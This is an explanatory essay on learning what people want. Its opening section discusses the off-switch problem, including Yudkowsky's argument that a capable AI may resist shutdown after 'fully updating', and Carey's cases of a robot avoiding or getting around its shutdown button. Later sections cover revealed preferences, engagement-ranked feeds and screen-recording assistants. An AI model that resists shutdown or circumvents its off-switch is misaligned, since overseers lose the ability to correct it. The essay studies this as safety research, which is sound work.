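Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another gap in their game, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

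Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An AI system that is uncertain about what people want, and believes that they know, seems to have a reason to let them shut it down. But it does better by staying on, learning everything it can from them, and then pursuing the resulting goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has "fully updated" and gains nothing more by deferring. A capable enough system will foresee this and may resist shutdown from the start.

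This does no harm if the system ends up with the right goal, but its method of learning may lead it to the wrong one, however much evidence it collects. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that was meant to learn what people want but, through some design error, considers only three possibilities: that they want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people rush to switch it off, it can ask for their favourite colour and carry on, with disastrous results, even though it has learned something true about them.

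In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in the same article, Russell replied that a system could be completely certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, it would keep observing, act cautiously and ask permission. People might object even to the machine staying switched on to gather information, for example because it is blocking a railway line, so the off-switch argument applies to that too. Russell added that people would still be much better off with the system than without it if its final goal were close enough to the true one to give them 99.9% of the value they could have had.

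Yudkowsky answered that a system can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering. He also thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from what they value. Unless the rule were perfect, the system would still need correction, but nobody would be able to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Russell disagree mainly about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence will fix. Research on IRL gives some support to Yudkowsky. Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite cook behaves the same way as the sensible one, so a broad prior can't separate them, and a broader prior includes more such pairs. Russell's figure of 99.9% also depends on the error having small consequences, but Skalse and Abate showed that small errors in the model of the person can have large ones. Still, neither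 result shows that a well-designed prior would lead to a disastrous goal, and a system that gives weight to the possibility of disaster has a strong reason to keep asking.

### Accepting shutdown for other reasons

Designers could avoid the tension by not making shutdown depend on uncertainty. The robot could be very confident about dinner and still stop when told to.

Carey tried the simplest version, in which a fixed piece of code makes the robot shut down on command regardless of what its reward function implies. This worked in the example with the wrong sign. The person first orders the safe action. A working robot obeys, for a result of 1, while a faulty one ignores the order and the person shuts it down before it does any harm, for a result of 0. The average result is 0.9 instead of a loss.

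But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the button works, it will. Rewarding it for shutting down makes working robots switch themselves off too, if the reward is large enough. Carey also considered giving the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This makes it indifferent to the button, but then any small advantage, such as a use for the button's parts, is enough to make it get around the button.

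Later proposals try to remove this weakness. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi ranks several goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a higher one, and proves that this meets criteria for accepting correction without requiring the system to be uncertain about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of changing a goal so that an agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button and neither prevents nor causes the press. Both results concern what an agent with a certain goal would do, so designers who use them still have to make sure that the robot has that goal.

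If the robot has a duty to stop, the cook will sometimes stop it by mistake. In the earlier example, a robot that is 95% reliable loses 0.5 per decision by obeying a cook who is wrong 10% of the time. But if the robot is only 60% reliable and overestimates its reliability as 95%, obeying gains 3 per decision. With those numbers, the duty is worth having if the chance that the robot's confidence is misplaced is more than about one in seven. A bigger possible disaster would lower that threshold.

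A system's duty to accept shutdown doesn't have to cover every person or every moment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the task as designing agents that accept shutdown requests in specified circumstances, which would allow a self-driving car to ignore a request from a toddler. Carey and Everitt added in 2023 that a system should keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down, and that the shutdown itself should do no harm. A robot that stops on command while oil is heating on the stove may still cause a kitchen fire.

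## Whether recorded behaviour shows what people want

Suppose the cook eats a whole bag of crisps most evenings and regrets it every time. Even with a perfect model of the cook, including how strong the habit is and which evenings the cook will resist, the robot still has to decide whether to buy more crisps.

The cook craves crisps and also wants to stop eating them. The robot hasn't made a mistake about the cook, so a better model won't help. People disagree about which desire the robot should act on, and about whether any record of behaviour could settle that question.

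### The case for trusting choices

Many economists would trust the purchases, because people have to spend money to buy crisps but not to say they would rather eat fruit. People who answer questions about their diet may also say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) says that aiming AI systems at revealed preferences has practical advantages, because machines can get the data and welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But the paper argues that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have authority over what a machine does, since satisfying them may be only a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy.

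For example, buying the crisps shows that the cook wanted them more than the money at that moment, but not that the cook would want a robot to keep the cupboard full of them.

A defender of revealed preference could reply that resisting is also behaviour. If the cook puts the crisps on the top shelf to make them harder to reach, the robot can see that too. But the robot has then seen two conflicting choices and needs a rule for deciding which one counts.

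The economist Amartya Sen objected to equating choice with preference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing something they expect to be worse for themselves because they think it is right. For example, a hungry cook may give the last portion to a guest out of commitment, and a robot that took this as evidence of what the cook enjoys would wrongly infer that the cook enjoys going hungry.

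Sen also showed that good manners can make choices look inconsistent. A guest offered a bowl with one apple politely takes nothing, but takes an apple if there are two. No fixed rewards for "apple" and "nothing" can explain this reversal, even with Boltzmann randomness. Designers can fix the model by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate action, but they will only think to do so if they already understand manners.

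### Reasons behind preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, partly because people construct them from values and reasons. For example, a cook may avoid cod because they believe it is overfished. If stocks recover, the cook will buy it again, but a robot that has learned only a low reward for cod has no basis for changing its behaviour.

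Another reason is that a reward function ranks any two outcomes, but people may not. When a guest asks a cook's opinion of a terrible homemade wine, the cook may have no fixed rate for trading honesty against kindness. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it isn't clear which ones a machine should satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people will trade their values off against each other. Choosing a driving route is probably such a task, which may help explain why inferred rewards worked well in Google Maps. Running a household involves many values that people don't trade off as readily.

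*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument about social norms. A cook who serves guests first may just be doing what a host does, but models based on preferences tend to explain the action by giving it its own reward or by finding some benefit to the cook. A robot that recognises the norm can work out that it doesn't apply when a guest insists on waiting for a hungry child to eat.

Watching is still useful despite these criticisms, because a robot can learn many customs that way. But people can follow a custom without approving of it. Negotiated standards could lead a robot to overrule someone with unusual tastes, such as a cook who really does like burnt onions. Revealed preference avoids this problem.

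### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media feeds are the best-studied case of machines treating behaviour as preference. A feed chooses the posts that people react to, so it does more than observe them. But feeds still show what can happen when a system acts on recorded behaviour at a large scale.

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets the algorithm selected. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed.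 Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

The table compares the algorithm's selection with the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

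Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent clearly more time on the platform with the algorithm than when they were shown the newest tweets. When judged by what people said they wanted, the algorithm was slightly better overall but worse for politics. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people wanted, but the overall average did not show the worse result for politics.

The differences in what people wanted are small. The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The study also covered only one moment in each person's feed.

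*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) linked a similar gap to one kind of behaviour. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and asked them about 19 basic values. Posts from accounts the users followed reflected the users' values, but the posts the algorithm favoured tended to conflict with them.

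*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that the mismatch showed up in replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a large influence on the ranking. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies had led X to show people more such posts. According to Bier, X then gave predicted replies 15 times the weight if the post came from a friend, which cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

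Part of the problem was therefore a wrong model of the person. Liking a post usually expresses approval, but replying angrily doesn't. Correcting that error wouldn't solve the problem of people doing things they would rather not do.

### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that can make its users worse off even though its only aim is their happiness. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side continues to the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective side wants. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue.

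After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Watching an item takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W.

A session has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average while still interested, and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives

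average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

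A platform that sees ten-item sessions can't tell from their length whether users are getting a value of 10 or nothing. If the content in the fourth row were any more tempting, users' reflective side would expect a loss and stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, its longest achievable sessions are worth nothing to the user.

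The model treats the reflective side's wishes as the person's real preferences. This is another assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour, and it will sometimes be wrong. An exhausted person may benefit from an hour of silly videos that their reflective side disapproves of.

In the model, impulse can prolong a session, but the reflective side decides whether to start one. Whether people come back is therefore better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. Similarly, the shopping list the cook writes on Saturday may be better evidence than what they eat at midnight.

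### Ranking by what people say they want

Platforms can also ask people what they want. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ranked people's feeds by the values they said they wanted to see. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

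*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 6,488 people received recommendations based either on their actual preferences or on the preferences they would ideally have. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off and were more likely to feel that their time had been well spent.

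Companies have since tried using people's answers in live products. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys that ask people, while they watch short videos, to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that Meta's earlier signals identified what people wanted to see with 48.3% precision, and that the survey model raised this to 63.2%. Meta reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction all improved.

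*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction and watch time both rose when another short-video platform used satisfaction questionnaires in a seven-day test on 5.1% of its main traffic. So a platform can sometimes satisfy people more without giving up engagement. But a week is too short to show whether people later regret the extra time. Meta's question also can't show whether people wish they watched fewer videos, because a video can match their interests perfectly even if they do.

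A platform can also be wrong to treat long sessions as a sign of weak self-control. In a field experiment, *SwitchTube* (2026) gave YouTube users a Focus mode built around searching and an Explore mode built around recommendations. Users rated Focus higher for satisfaction, control and fit with their goals, and they also spent more time in it, a median of 145 minutes compared with 117 in Explore.

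Asking people what they want also has problems, because they may sincerely want a one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the participant said they wanted to see similar ones. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common.

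People also leave things out when they describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people write descriptions of a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of posts that would help or annoy them. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one based on their own description, and 29% preferred the original. Participants who received similar instructions but no interview were almost evenly split. A robot that only watches people can't ask them these questions.

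A system that acts on people's preferences may also change them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Their later clicks are therefore partly evidence of the feed's effect on them. A robot that silently watches the cook avoids this problem at first, but once it starts filling the cupboard, it can strengthen the habits it learned from.

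### Inferring goals from a computer screen

A feed records what people do in one app, but other systems record everything on a person's screen. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes an early example, Microsoft software that calculated the probabilities of a user's possible goals from their actions and questions. The software became the basis for the Office Assistant in Office '97.

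Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, replaced the list of possible goals with a language model that describes the user in ordinary sentences:

1. The system takes screenshots and tries to block any that contain information the user wouldn't expect it to keep, such as bank details.
2. The model writes statements about the user, gives its reasons, and rates its confidence in each. From a wedding invitation, it might conclude with certainty that the user has an invitation, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need a suit.
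3. The system searches its earlier statements for related ones, giving more weight to those that are still current.
4. The model revises the related statements and its confidence in them.

In one test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its statements accurate. Two simpler versions without the search step scored 73% and 74%, which wasn't significantly different. One of these versions also gave confidence ratings, and the full system's main advantage over it was that its ratings were more reliable.

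In a second test, an assistant called Gumbo silently watched five people's screens for a day, then offered help for four days while it kept learning. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate. They rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About a fifth of its suggestions were on the right track but failed when it tried to carry them out.

The confidence ratings did less well in this test. Their average squared error was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by rating every statement 50% likely. Shaikh and colleagues report that the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much in a system that acts on its conclusions.

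An accurate statement about someone isn't always enough for a machine to work out how to help them. Gumbo correctly inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job, but that doesn't determine whether it should look for vacancies. Shaikh and colleagues warn that an accurate model could help people indulge themselves, for instance by cancelling meetings with their academic adviser to make time for ice cream.

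*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) points out that the goals such systems infer usually concern a single task or session. Someone who spends an evening correcting a spreadsheet may want to keep a small charity running or to get a promotion. The paper proposes that the system work out these larger goals with the user instead of relying on watching alone.

Screen recordings are better suited to learning what people do and how they do it than what they want. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) uses more than 360,000 actions from a month of 20 people's phone activity to train systems to predict each person's next action. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) divides recordings into tasks and smaller objectives to capture expertise that people never write down. AI agents can then learn from the resulting models of how people work.

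### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. The company wanted to build agents that help people with everyday computer tasks, and argued that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). It said it wouldn't use the data for anything else.

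More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the programme, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative. By early June, Meta was letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later that month, it paused the whole programme because sensitive data had become visible throughout the company, as Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

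Meta's stated purpose was fairly modest. To learn how employees fill in an expense form, an agent needs to see which menus they open and what they do when the form rejects a date. Keystrokes and clicks are good evidence of that, and the agent doesn't need to know what employees value in life.

The reasons for someone's actions are harder to learn from such a log. Suppose a manager opens an expense claim, waits four minutes and rejects it. The manager may have phoned the employee and learned that the claim was a duplicate. The log contains the pause and the click but not the reason, so an agent might learn to reject similar claims that are valid.

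A log also leaves out most of what people chose not to do. An employee who could open a colleague's salary record but considers it wrong produces the same clicks as one who never thought of it. An agent with the same access needs to know that the record is off limits, but it can't tell from thousands of hours of logs why almost nobody opened it. The logs may even include a few cases in which a payroll clerk opened it for a good reason.

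The option to pause recording could widen this gap. Employees would probably use it before handling something private, so the recordings would contain fewer examples of people being careful with sensitive information. The option is still worth having because it protects employees, but designers would have to teach the agent about confidentiality another way.

### People who know they are being watched

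Gumbo's five users reacted to being watched in different ways. One wondered at first, "do I need to be careful what I say?", but stopped worrying after a day. Another stayed aware of it throughout the study and found it "kind of scary", and a third had no reservations. These remarks don't show how much anyone changed their behaviour, and the sample is tiny. But they suggest a recording could mix cautious behaviour from the first day with ordinary behaviour from later, and that the mix could differ between people.

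People may also change their behaviour deliberately to influence what a system learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn into listening to distracting music for longer. Suppose they listen for 40 minutes when the app plays calm music and 60 minutes when it plays distracting music. An app that maximises listening time will choose the distracting music. To get calm music instead, the person has to refuse the distracting music more than a third of the time, so that its average drops below 40 minutes. They would have played the music they refuse if the app were not learning from them.

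People's behaviour can still be a good guide to what they want when they know they are being watched. A cook who knows that the robot will reproduce their habits may avoid crisps for a month, and this may be how they would choose to live on reflection. Or they may only be embarrassed, and be annoyed later when there are no crisps in the house. Their behaviour during that month would look the same to the robot in both cases.

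When an agent is learning how to do a job, the change in people's behaviour from being recorded is more likely to be harmful. Employees who know their company is recording them may follow the official procedure instead of the shortcut that makes the work possible. But they may also hide bad shortcuts that an agent is better off not learning, such as approving forms without reading them.

### Whose behaviour the system records

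The people a system learns from may also differ from the people it will serve. Gumbo's five users all knew the researchers or knew someone who did, because few others would trust such a system with their screens. Shaikh and colleagues think their results apply best to technical people who are familiar with AI. Meta wanted its agents to help with everyday tasks, but its employees are not typical computer users.

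Suppose 80% of the recorded employees send messages without checking them again, while 80% of the agent's eventual users want to check every message first. An agent that learns the most common habit will suit four out of five employees and one out of five users. Recording the same employees for another year would make the agent more certain of a habit that doesn't suit most of its users.

Researchers can correct for known differences between their sample and the population, as Epstein and colleagues did by matching on ethnicity, gender and party. The reasons people refuse to take part are harder to correct for. If the employees who care most about privacy ask to be exempt, the recordings will come mainly from people who mind less about sharing information, and an agent could learn to share too freely.

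Even a representative sample can contain behaviour that nobody should copy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that data about people's preferences can reflect entrenched discrimination. If managers throughout an industry pass over applicants with foreign names, an agent that learns from an accurate record of their choices will do the same when it sorts applications, even for a manager who would be ashamed to see the pattern.
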